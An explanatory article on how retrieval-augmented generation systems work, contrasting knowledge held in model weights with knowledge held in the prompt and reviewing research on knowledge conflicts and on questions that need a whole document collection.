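# What a retrieval-augmented language model knows of its knowledge base, and which parts decide how reliable it is

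## How a retrieval-augmented model answers a question

A retrieval-augmented system searches a document collection, called the knowledge base or corpus, and puts passages from it into a language model's prompt. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes anything. The model that reads the prompt and writes the answer is called the base model. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Companies use RAG systems to answer questions about their own policies and products, and versions for lawyers and doctors search case law or clinical guidelines.

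Retrieval is used because language models have two limits, which LangChain, a maker of software for building these systems, lists in its documentation. A model cannot take in an entire corpus at once, and its training data stops at some date. Searching the corpus when a question is asked gets around both limits. In IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?*, Luis Lastras, a director of language technologies there, compares this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. The comparison slightly overstates the model's access, because a student in an open-book exam can look through the whole book, while the base model in the standard design gets only a few pages that a separate program picked out.

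A small collection doesn't need to be searched. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* advised developers with less than 200,000 tokens of material, about 500 pages, to put all of it in the prompt. Most companies have more than that. Suppose a company's knowledge base holds 100,000 passages of 300 tokens each, for a total of 30 million tokens, or about 75,000 pages at Anthropic's rate. An employee there wants to know whether she can take vacation in half days.

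### Preparing the collection

Much of the work happens before she asks. A program first splits every document into passages, or chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as single units. According to Anthropic, they are usually no more than a few hundred tokens long. OpenAI's retrieval service cuts files into passages of 800 tokens by default, and each passage shares 400 tokens with the next, so a sentence cut off in one passage will probably appear whole in its neighbour. The example company's passages do not overlap, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

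An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meaning get nearby vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and p is the vector of a passage. The closer the value is to 1, the closer the two vectors are to pointing in the same direction. OpenAI's guide illustrates the advantage of embeddings over keyword matching with the question of when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap and 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% and 28%, so only embedding similarity ranks the landing sentence first.

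Every vector has the same length, however much its passage contains. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for an older interface, lists a default length of 256 numbers, and a vector that short inevitably loses some of the passage's detail.

The vectors go into a vector store, a database that finds the stored vectors nearest to a given one. The store keeps each vector with the text of its passage and metadata such as the file name or date, which developers can use to restrict a search to one region or one year. According to Aalto University's course page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a single JSON file is enough for a small exercise, and PostgreSQL, an ordinary database, can search vectors with an extension. Vector stores that OpenAI's customers have created since November 2025 can each hold up to 100 million files.

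This phase doesn't change the base model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The company may not even have chosen a base model yet.

### Answering the question

When the employee's question arrives, the system embeds it, normally with the same embedding model used for the passages, and looks up the nearest passages in the store. An exact search compares the question's vector with all 100,000 stored vectors. *RAG-Stack* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for choosing how to configure these systems, points out that exact search always finds the nearest passages but scales poorly, so production systems use approximate indexes, which skip most candidates and sometimes miss a good one.

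Many systems add steps to this basic process. Some rewrite the question before searching. In one of OpenAI's examples, a polite request for the height of the main office building becomes the query "primary office building height". Others split a complicated question into several searches and run them in parallel.

Keyword search is a more important addition. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, uses no embeddings. Each shared word adds to a document's score, and rare words add more than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula adjusts for the document's length. Anthropic gives the example of a technician searching for "Error code TS-999". An embedding model may return passages about error codes in general, while BM25 looks for that exact string. Systems that run both searches merge the two ranked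 lists, typically by scoring each passage on its position in each list.

Another model, the reranker, then scores each candidate passage for its relevance to the question. Scoring the entire collection this way would take too much computation, so the reranker gets only the candidates from the faster search. In its experiments, Anthropic retrieved 150 passages, scored them all with a reranker, and kept the top 20.

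The retriever performs the whole search step, from query to ranked list. It passes on the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, and the developer sets k. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default and allows up to fifty. If the example company keeps k at ten, its base model reads 3,000 of the collection's 30 million tokens, or 0.01%. That is about seven to eight pages out of 75,000. Raising k to fifty would bring the share to 0.05%.

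### What the base model receives

The system now pastes the text of those ten passages into a prompt. In the sample code of OpenAI's guide, an instruction to answer concisely from the provided sources comes first, followed by the passages under the label "Sources", and then the user's query. For the employee's question, the finished prompt might read like this (the passages are invented):

> Answer the query using only the sources below. If they do not contain the answer, say so.
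>
> Sources:
>
> (leave-policy.pdf) Staff may book annual leave in whole or half days. A half day counts as four hours …
>
> (payroll-faq.docx) Unused leave appears on the December payslip …
>
> … and eight more passages of the same length …
>
> Query: Can I take my vacation in half days?

All of this is plain text, and the base model would process it the same way if the employee had typed every word herself. The text doesn't include the vectors, which were needed only for the search, or a list or even a count of the other 99,990 passages. The base model has no link to the store, so it can't check whether a better passage exists.

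OpenAI's sample code discards some of what the store returns. Each search result comes with a similarity score, and the page of results includes a flag showing whether there are more. The function that formats the passages copies only each passage's text, file name and file identifier. A developer could easily add the scores, but they would describe only the ten passages returned, not the rest of the collection.

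The base model generates its answer from this prompt, token by token. It draws on both the supplied text and the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Developers often instruct the model to use only the supplied text; Aalto University's template, for instance, forbids reliance on outside knowledge. But the instruction is only more text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it.

### Where the design came from

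*Search and Retrieval in Agentic LLMs* (2026), a textbook chapter, traces many of the ideas in today's pipelines directly to information retrieval, a field that predates neural networks by decades. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" and the basic combination of retrieval with a language model in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

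They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and embedded each one. Their generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). It did not read the retrieved passages together, as a base model does now. It read the question with one passage at a time, and the system then combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

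In this formula, x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z is one of the top-k passages. The retriever supplies p(z | x), the weight of each passage, and the generator supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given that passage. A variant applies the weighting at every token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system exactly matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model in the comparison that answered from its weights alone, which had 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%.

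The same researchers also tested whether they could update the system by replacing its documents. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one, using an index of Wikipedia from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the two mismatched pairings of index and year, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers did not retrain any part of the system between runs, so for this kind of question the answer depended mostly on which documents the system could search.

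Present-day systems still separate retrieval from generation but no longer train the two together. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that embeds questions, so a bad answer could lead to a correction in the search. They left the passage vectors fixed because recomputing them during training takes a lot of computation. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, placed retrieved documents in front of an unmodified language model's input and found large gains in language modelling without further training. Their approach works even for a model that outsiders can reach only through its vendor's interface. The example company does essentially the same thing, and can buy the embedding model, the store and the base model from three different vendors. But wrong answers provide no training signal for the search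 unless the company's engineers build one.

The other large change is the search agent, a language model that issues its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop. The older pipeline, as LangChain describes it, always retrieves once and answers in a single model call.

### Two claims about the design

People often claim that the model is not aware of its whole knowledge base. For the pipeline described so far, this follows almost directly from the prompt, which contains ten passages. The model has no access to the others while it writes. The meaning of "aware" needs more careful treatment, as does the case of an agent that can search repeatedly.

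The other claim is that the reliability of the answers depends on the search components as well as the base model. An example from Aalto University shows why someone might think so. A student asks a course assistant whether there is a penalty for late submission. The collection includes a policy passage, which sets a deduction of 5% per day, and a calendar passage, which gives only the deadline. If the retriever returns both, the model has the information it needs. If it returns only the calendar passage, the model may answer just as confidently without the penalty rule in its prompt.

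ByteByteGo, a software newsletter, overstates the claim when it says that no language model, however good, can answer correctly if the embedding model fails. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it, because BART had learned some facts from public sources in training. But no outside model is likely to have been trained on the example company's leave policy, so the newsletter's claim is much closer to the truth for questions about that policy.

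In the 2020 experiments, the choice of retriever also mattered much more on one task than on another. Replacing the trained retriever with BM25 lowered accuracy on the development questions of Natural Questions from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever, 75.1% against 74.5%, perhaps because the claims to be checked were full of names.

The base model still matters, since it can ignore a good passage. Zhang and colleagues describe how the stages depend on one another. Passing on more passages can improve answers when a strong reranker filters out the irrelevant ones or when the base model handles long prompts well, but it can make answers worse when a weaker model receives the extra passages unfiltered.

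## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

The example company's base model can explain what a payslip is without any documents, but it needs the leave policy in its prompt to say that a half day of leave counts as four hours. The explanation of a payslip comes from parametric knowledge, which a model can state from its trained weights alone. The half-day rule is contextual knowledge, which a model can state only because the text is in its current prompt.

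*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicting information in programming tasks, defines parametric knowledge formally. It divides a prompt into a context c and a query q, and takes the model's response to the query alone:

y_PK = M(q)

A fact is contextual knowledge if it appears in M(c, q), the model's response to the context and question together, but not in M(q), its response to the question alone. The context can be any text that arrives with the question. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) includes user instructions and the output of software tools, along with retrieved documents.

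Knowledge in this sense can be false. A model that names the same wrong producer for a film every time has that answer in its weights, which is why Xie, Zhang and colleagues kept such answers in their experiments for *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023).

### Three tests

The simplest test, called a closed-book test, is to remove the text and ask again. Many researchers use PopQA for this, a set of 14,000 questions about famous and obscure subjects. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built it for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Jeripity Venkata (2026) put 450 of these questions to five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 39.6%.

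A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows from its weights, because another wording of the question may get another answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts something as a model's own knowledge only if the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase and rejects the alternatives. Models also guess, and Mallen and colleagues noticed that they tend to say "red" when asked for the colour of something. A test of knowledge in the weights should also leave passages out of the prompt. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models dropped their trained answers in over 60% of cases once a passage preceded the question, whether or not it was relevant.

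Another test is to change the text in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A model asked who directed the obscure film *Supercock* may answer "Gus Trikonis" from its weights. Jeripity Venkata prefaced the question with a sentence naming David Nutter instead. If the model then answers "David Nutter", it is using the prompt.

How often a model follows its prompt doesn't show whether it had an answer of its own, so the result has to be compared with the model's closed-book score. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one. The smaller models in the study, including all the versions of GPT-2, also recalled none of the books' authors in the closed-book test, so this finding doesn't show that they trusted the prompt over their own knowledge.

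The last test is to start a new conversation without the passage and see whether any of the leave policy remains. None will, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights. Within one conversation, a model appears to remember because the application resends the earlier messages each time. Jeripity Venkata reset the session between questions and, for runs that required the model to have already committed to an answer, pasted that answer into the new prompt. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, which works in much the same way, so those notes are also contextual knowledge.

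### Updating, deletion, citation and private data

Training doesn't store documents individually in the weights, and a model is much more likely to be able to recall a fact that appears often in its training data. Mallen and colleagues tested models on the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. A model with 20 billion parameters answered 16% correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. By contrast, a model processes the text of its prompt afresh on each call, so it can read a rule found only in one company's handbook as easily as it can read a prompt that states the capital of France.

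If the company shortens its half day, someone replaces one passage and embeds the new version. The next prompt that includes the passage will contain the new rule. Lewis and colleagues' system similarly named new officeholders once it had a newer copy of Wikipedia. Changing a fact in the weights takes more training or a direct edit. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two checks for such edits: whether the change was precise, and what happened to related knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues mention Spain's defeat of Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. A model edited to answer "Spain" to "Who are the world champions?" might still describe Argentina as the holders when asked about Argentina.

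Once the company removes a passage and its vector from the store, the retriever can't put it in a prompt again. The weights have no corresponding entry to remove, and Xie and colleagues noted that methods for editing them had typically not been tested for their effect on the rest of the model. Deleting a public document from the knowledge base also doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it in training.

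A model can cite a retrieved passage by repeating the file name that comes with it. Tracing an answer from the weights to a source is much harder, even for researchers with the full training data. *Test of Time* (2025) describes an attempt with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training documents are public. The researchers asked questions about 40 scientific papers from those documents and ranked a sample of 10,000 documents by their estimated influence on each answer. The right paper came first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of ordinary questions written by a language model. A citation from a retrieval-augmented system doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage, because the model may have answered from its weights and attached the file name of the closest passage. Changing the passage and checking whether the answer changes would reveal this.

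Private data is the strongest practical reason to keep knowledge out of the weights. A retriever can check an employee's permissions before it passes on a salary file. All users of a model share the same weights, so if those weights contain the salaries, the company has to rely on the model not to reveal them. Retrieval doesn't keep the data entirely inside the company, however, because the retrieved passage is still sent to whoever runs the base model.

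### Cases where the line blurs

At least part of a knowledge base of public documents was probably in the model's training data, so the system may give right answers without help from the retriever. *Evaluating RAG System Performance* (Dige, Willes and Emerson, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on questions about 609 news articles from September to December 2023. The older version's training data stopped in April, before any of the articles appeared, while the newer version's ran to December and presumably included many of them. The scores, from 0 to 1, combine factual overlap with similarity of meaning, so they aren't percentages of right answers.

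| Version of GPT-4 | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to April 2023 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| Data to December 2023 | 0.377 | 0.514 | 0.137 |

With retrieval, the two models score almost the same. Only the closed-book scores suggest that the newer model already had some of the material in its weights, and that retrieval therefore contributed less to its score.

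A company usually can't look up what a model was trained on. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that vendors of closed models don't disclose their training data, and *Test of Time* adds that the developers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen release weights but not training data. Researchers call the overlap between training data and test material contamination. It takes several forms. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes training on a test question from training on its source document without the question and answer. The second is more likely for a knowledge base.

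Statistical detectors give only a rough indication of whether a model was trained on a document. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), training data consistently scored near 100% on one such detector, but some related material outside the training set scored as high as 60%. The company therefore can't tell from a middling score whether a model was trained on the company's handbook or on many similar ones.

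A model may not have learned much from a document even if it was in the training data. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes short training runs on encyclopedia pages chosen because they contained the answers to a test. Repeating the pages produced a score of only 59.5%. Adding rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs raised it by 6.9 points. So a company learns more by testing the model on its own questions, without retrieval, than by finding out whether its documents were in the training data.

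Other answers need both sources. Suppose a passage says that the office closes on every US federal holiday, and an employee asks about the Fourth of July. The passage gives the rule, but the model has to know from training that the date is a federal holiday. Removing the passage removes the answer, and reversing the rule reverses it. Judging by these tests, the whole answer would seem to come from the prompt. The model's contribution shows only if someone replaces "every US federal holiday" with a category the model doesn't know, such as "all Founders' Circle days", because the passage then no longer settles the question. A model can therefore answer correctly from an incomplete passage by supplying the missing fact itself. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, every answer depends on the weights in a broad sense, because the model learned to read in training, so the distinction between the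 two sources is useful for facts but much less so for skills.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a collection in an attempt to store the collection in the weights. Knowledge learned this way is parametric because it remains after the text is gone. Dige and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, with questions made from 500 decisions of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. They tested it on those decisions and on 100 later ones.

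| Llama-3-8B | Decisions used in fine-tuning | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| With retrieval | 0.562 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.582 | 0.580 |

Fine-tuning alone did far less than retrieval. It also helped slightly more on the later decisions (0.065) than on the ones the model had trained on (0.052), which is hard to explain if the model was memorising cases. The model probably learned more about how courts write and what a good answer looks like than about the cases themselves. Yandex, citing work by Gekhman and colleagues, also warns that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and that intensive training on new facts can make them invent more.

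Background knowledge can also determine which passages are retrieved, but only when the model writes or rewrites the query. Suppose an employee asks what happens to the shares she was promised if she quits early. A model familiar with employment contracts might search for "forfeiture of unvested equity", which is probably the policy's wording, while a model without that vocabulary might search for her own words and miss the policy. Once the passage is in the prompt, the answer counts as coming from the passage under all three tests, although the model found it only because of what it already knew.

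### When the two sources disagree

Early experiments on such disagreements, which researchers call knowledge conflicts, seemed to contradict one another. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata. Xie and colleagues suspected that the altered passages were too clumsy. Their example of such a passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. When they had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead, models mostly accepted them. When GPT-4 was given only two of these false passages, it kept its trained answer in 8.9% of the PopQA cases where it chose one side. When it was given one false passage and one that supported its trained answer, it kept that answer in 65.4%.

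In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 experiments, how often answers followed a false sentence also depended on the set-up. The table gives the percentage that did so when the sentence appeared alone, when it came after the model's own earlier answer, and when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the document and use the model's own knowledge. The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions.

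| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

DeepSeek's 53.4% is partly due to hedging, since the model gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time.

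Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the famous ones. This is mostly good news for the example company, because the model has no trained answer about its leave policy to override. Public facts that change are more worrying. An earlier study discussed in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute predicted resistance to new text better than popularity did. People often use retrieval to update those facts.

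The low figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 in the last column offer only limited reassurance, because Jeripity Venkata's prompt made the task easier. It contained a single bare sentence and a warning that the document might be wrong. Sun and colleagues also told models to rely on their own knowledge, but used full passages, many of them realistic. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

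The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, isn't fully reliable either. When Sun and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, the model scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones it agreed with. Developers give the same kind of instruction when they write "use only the sources below."

The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But in one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. A percentage for how much a model relies on its prompt therefore means little without the wording used to measure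 it.

Users could catch errors more easily if models told them when a document contradicted what the models had learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested this with 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. Without a document, all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could answer each question correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then supplied a convincing document supporting a wrong answer, such as one recommending the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest.

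In the multiple-choice version, the models gave the document's answer more than half the time. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the text meant for the user. In more realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged a problem fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. A model is therefore likely to leave an outdated but plausible guideline in a medical knowledge base unflagged, even if it could have given the current answer without the document.

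These experiments used mostly artificial documents, and Jeripity Venkata warns that such results don't reliably carry over to real retrieval systems. Real systems also retrieve several passages, which may contradict one another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 5,781 such test cases for *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, and all seven models they tested had trouble with them. Xie and colleagues found that when passages conflict, a model often favours whichever one matches its weights.

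### A smaller model with search

Yandex found that a smaller model that could search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one that could not. Mallen and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2022, when a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retriever beat GPT-3 on the least popular PopQA questions.

To find out why, Yandex's engineers collected web pages that helped answer the test questions and checked whether the training data included them. Only 35% were in the final training data. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw collection, and the other 41% had never been in it. The larger model's disadvantage came partly from what its developers had left out of its training data.

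Better training data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. The model Yandex released has 80 billion parameters and scored 86.5% without search on the company's own test of short Russian-language facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters, scored 83.2%. But on TriviaQA, an English test, Yandex's model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's scored 89.4%. Yandex had concentrated on the topics its users ask about.

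Despite the result for search, Yandex wants its models to learn a broad range of facts. A complex question may require several facts and several searches, which take time and fill the prompt with irrelevant text. Knowledge of a field also helps a model write good queries. Yandex gives these as reasons for its design but doesn't measure either one separately.

It did measure the harm from irrelevant text. An earlier training mixture had made the model rely too heavily on supplied documents, and adding documents without the answer cut its scores on factual questions by 30–40% relative to no documents. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%. Mallen and colleagues had found that retrieval corrected GPT-3's wrong answers on 17% of PopQA questions but made its right answers wrong on 10%. In those harmful cases, the retrieved passage contained the answer only 14%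 of the time, compared with 42% overall.

Yandex's solution is to teach the model widely useful, stable facts and leave rare or recent ones to search. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version of this, retrieving only when the popularity of a question's subject fell below a threshold. Their best system reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best system that handled every question the same way. But the threshold depended on Wikipedia page views, and a company's internal documents have no such public measure of popularity.

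## What it would mean for the model to be aware of its knowledge base

Suppose the example company makes water pumps, and in 240 of its 100,000 passages a technician reports a leaking seal. A manager asks the system how many service reports mention this fault. The retriever returns ten of the 240 passages, and the base model has to answer from those ten.

Whether the model is aware of the other 230 depends on what "aware" means. Leaving consciousness aside, it could mean four things:

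1. The model can get a particular item when someone asks for it, such as the report on one customer's pump.
2. It knows what the collection contains, for example that there are service reports and that they go back to 2019.
3. It knows what the collection lacks, for example that no report describes an electrical fire.
4. It knows how much of the collection it has examined.

A standard system, which searches once and then answers, can fetch items, though not always the right ones, and the retriever does this rather than the base model. The system has none of the other three kinds of awareness. Its prompt doesn't list or count the other passages, so the model can't infer whether the ten passages it received came from a collection of 12 or 100,000. File names such as leave-policy.pdf hint at what else the company stores, but they are a tiny sample picked for one question.

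Morrissey (2026) makes the same complaint about retrieval in *ReadingMachine*, a description of software for reading entire collections. Morrissey writes that the system "has no visibility into what has been excluded", so omissions are common and hard to detect.

### Two collections, one prompt

The collection can affect the answer only through the passages that the retriever returns. With C for the collection, q for the question, R_k(q, C) for the top-k passages and M for the base model:

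answer = M(q, R_k(q, C))

The developer's instructions and the model's weights matter too, but they stay the same whatever is in the collection. Now take two collections that give the same top-k passages for a question:

R_k(q, C₁) = R_k(q, C₂)

The two prompts are identical, so the model can't tell the collections apart. If the right answer differs between them, the model can't be reliable on both.

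In the example, suppose someone deletes 100 of the 230 reports that the model never received. An exact vector search scores each passage separately, so the deletion doesn't change the other scores, and the search returns the same ten reports. The right answer falls from 240 to 140, but the prompt is identical. The model will therefore give the same answer as before, whether that was "ten" or a correct guess of 240, which is now wrong.

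Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers, but this doesn't help the model be right about both collections. The chances of answering "240" and "140" can't add up to more than 100%, so the model is right at most half the time on average across the two collections. With five such collections and five different right answers, the limit is 20%.

In some systems, the deletion could change which passages the retriever returns. Removing documents changes how rare each word is, which can alter a BM25 ranking, and an approximate index may take a different route through the remaining vectors. The model still couldn't work out how many reports there are from seeing a slightly different set of ten passages.

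*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact answer to a "find all" question as the union of what every passage in the collection contributes. A top-k system takes the union over only k passages, so when more than k are relevant, it will undercount even if the retriever's ranking and the model's reading are perfect.

The model can still safely make any claim that the retrieved passages establish by themselves, such as "At least ten reports mention a leaking seal", which is true of both collections. But an unseen passage can falsify totals and claims that use words like "none", "all", "most" or "latest". Answers to ordinary questions can depend on unseen passages too. For example, the answer that staff may take half days assumes that no newer passage has replaced the rule. The risk is smaller in this case, because a newer version of the policy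 would probably resemble the question as closely as the old one does, so the retriever would be likely to return both.

An apparent exception is when one of the ten passages comes from an annual review in which someone had already counted 240 leaks. The model could then give the right total, but only because someone else had gone through the reports. The total in the review would still be 240 after the deletion.

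### Tests with whole-collection questions

*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces GlobalQA, a set of more than 13,000 questions about over 2,000 résumés. The questions ask for counts, highest or lowest values, sorted lists and the top entries in a ranking. About 43% of them need information from more than 20 résumés, and the most demanding need 50. To make the answer key complete, the researchers had a language model search the whole collection for relevant résumés that their own searches had missed.

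They tested five existing methods with Qwen2.5, a family of small open-weight models, and each search returned 20 documents. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. With the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, the best method was the plain design that retrieves once, and it scored 1.51. On two older test sets whose questions each need only a few documents, most of the same methods scored between 13 and 41.

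The researchers' own system, GlobalRAG, retrieves whole documents, uses a second model to filter them, and passes the results to small programs that count and sort. It scored 6.63, with nearly all of the improvement coming from sorting, ranking and finding extremes. On counting it scored 0.01, worse than the plain design's 0.93.

Scores this low are only partly due to missing documents. A count that is off by one gets no credit, and the models were small and are now old, so a current model would probably do better with the same passages. But the retriever also did badly. The plain design got about 8 out of 100 on a separate F1 score comparing the 20 returned documents with the ones needed, and a better base model couldn't have recovered the missing documents.

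Counting accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how much a system has seen. Zhu and colleagues wrote 362 questions about 45 research papers, such as how many datasets the papers use for a certain task. They then mixed in unrelated documents until only about 1% of the 16,294 passages were relevant. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, plain retrieval found 0.8% of the relevant passages, yet its counts were off by only 2.3 on average. Their own method, which filters the whole collection in several rounds and can restore passages it has discarded, found 21%, but its counts were off by 3.2. This is probably because more than half of the right answers were five or less, so a small guess was rarely far off. Without the unrelated documents, their method found 62% of the relevant passages and its counts were the closest.

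*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture because it tests the same model with and without retrieval. The researchers collected long financial, educational and property documents full of figures. A typical question is how many companies took in more cash from financing than from their operations. To get reliable answers, they had three language models extract the figures from each document, kept only those that a clear majority of the extractions agreed on, and put them in a table, which they queried for each answer. The systems under test got the original documents, not the table.

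There were 329 questions at each of four sizes, from 128,000 to 10 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro used in three ways. The "memory agent" reads the whole collection piece by piece, rewriting a fixed-size set of notes as it goes, then answers from the notes.

| Size limit of collection | Everything in the prompt | Retrieval | Memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
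| 128,000 tokens | 80.2 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
| 4 million | too long | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| 10 million | too long | 1.2 | 11.1 |

With the smallest knowledge base, the model scored 24 points lower using retrieval than when given the full text, from which it could often answer the questions. In most subject areas at the two largest sizes, the retriever returned fewer passages than there were documents. Lu and colleagues note that this made accurate answers impossible, much as a reader given ten reports can't tell that there are 240 in total.

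The example company's collection is three times larger than the largest one in CorpusQA. But its employees mostly ask about single rules. These results don't apply to such questions, which need one or two passages.

### Summaries and inventories

The two-collections argument assumes that the prompt contains nothing computed from the rest of the collection, that the model reads only k passages, and that its weights hold no information about the collection. Developers can change any of these conditions.

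The simplest change is to add a description of the whole collection to every prompt. A table of faults with the number of reports for each would contain the answer to the manager's question, and if the company kept it up to date, the number would fall to 140 after the deletion. But the table helps only with questions its designer expected. If the manager asks how many of the leaks happened in winter and the table doesn't record dates, two collections can again have the same table and the same ten passages even though the correct answers differ.

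A list of document titles is useful for more questions but has less detail. If the company's passages came from 5,000 documents with titles of 15 tokens each, the list would take 75,000 tokens, which would fit in a current model's prompt. The list would show that no document has the title "Travel policy", but the model couldn't conclude from this that the company has no rules on travel, because the payroll FAQ might contain some.

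Models may also need training to use such a list well. In *STAIR (STructure Aware Information Retriever)*, Kumar, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, a textbook's table of contents and asked it which section would answer a question. Across 18 textbooks, its first choice was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for a BM25 search of the text. A stronger model would probably do better, but section titles leave out most of what the sections contain.

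GraphRAG was an influential attempt by Microsoft researchers to summarise a collection in more depth. Edge, Trinh and colleagues introduced it in *From Local to Global* (2024) to answer questions about an entire collection, such as what its main themes are. A language model reads every passage in advance and lists the people, organisations and other entities in it, along with the relationships between them. A program joins these into a network and divides it into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities. The model summarises each community, then uses those summaries to summarise larger communities.

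To answer a question, the model goes through the summaries in batches, writes a partial answer from each, and rates how helpful that answer is from 0 to 100. The system discards answers rated zero, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer. The two-collections argument doesn't apply here because every passage could influence the summaries.

The researchers compared GraphRAG with ordinary vector retrieval on podcast transcripts (about 1 million tokens) and news articles (about 1.7 million tokens). A language model wrote 125 broad questions for each collection, and a language model judged which of two answers was more comprehensive. The methods that covered the whole collection won 72% to 83% of these comparisons. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) casts some doubt on such win rates. When the same method had produced both answers, the judge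 tended to prefer the one it read first. Answer length also affected the verdict.

Edge and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each answer, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Ordinary retrieval produced 25 to 27 claims per answer, and the methods that covered the whole collection produced 31 to 34. However, GraphRAG did not produce significantly more claims than a simpler method that skipped the network and went through all the original text for each question. Its main advantage was that it processed less text per question. For the podcasts, the top-level summaries came to about 27,000 tokens, compared with about 1 million for the full text.

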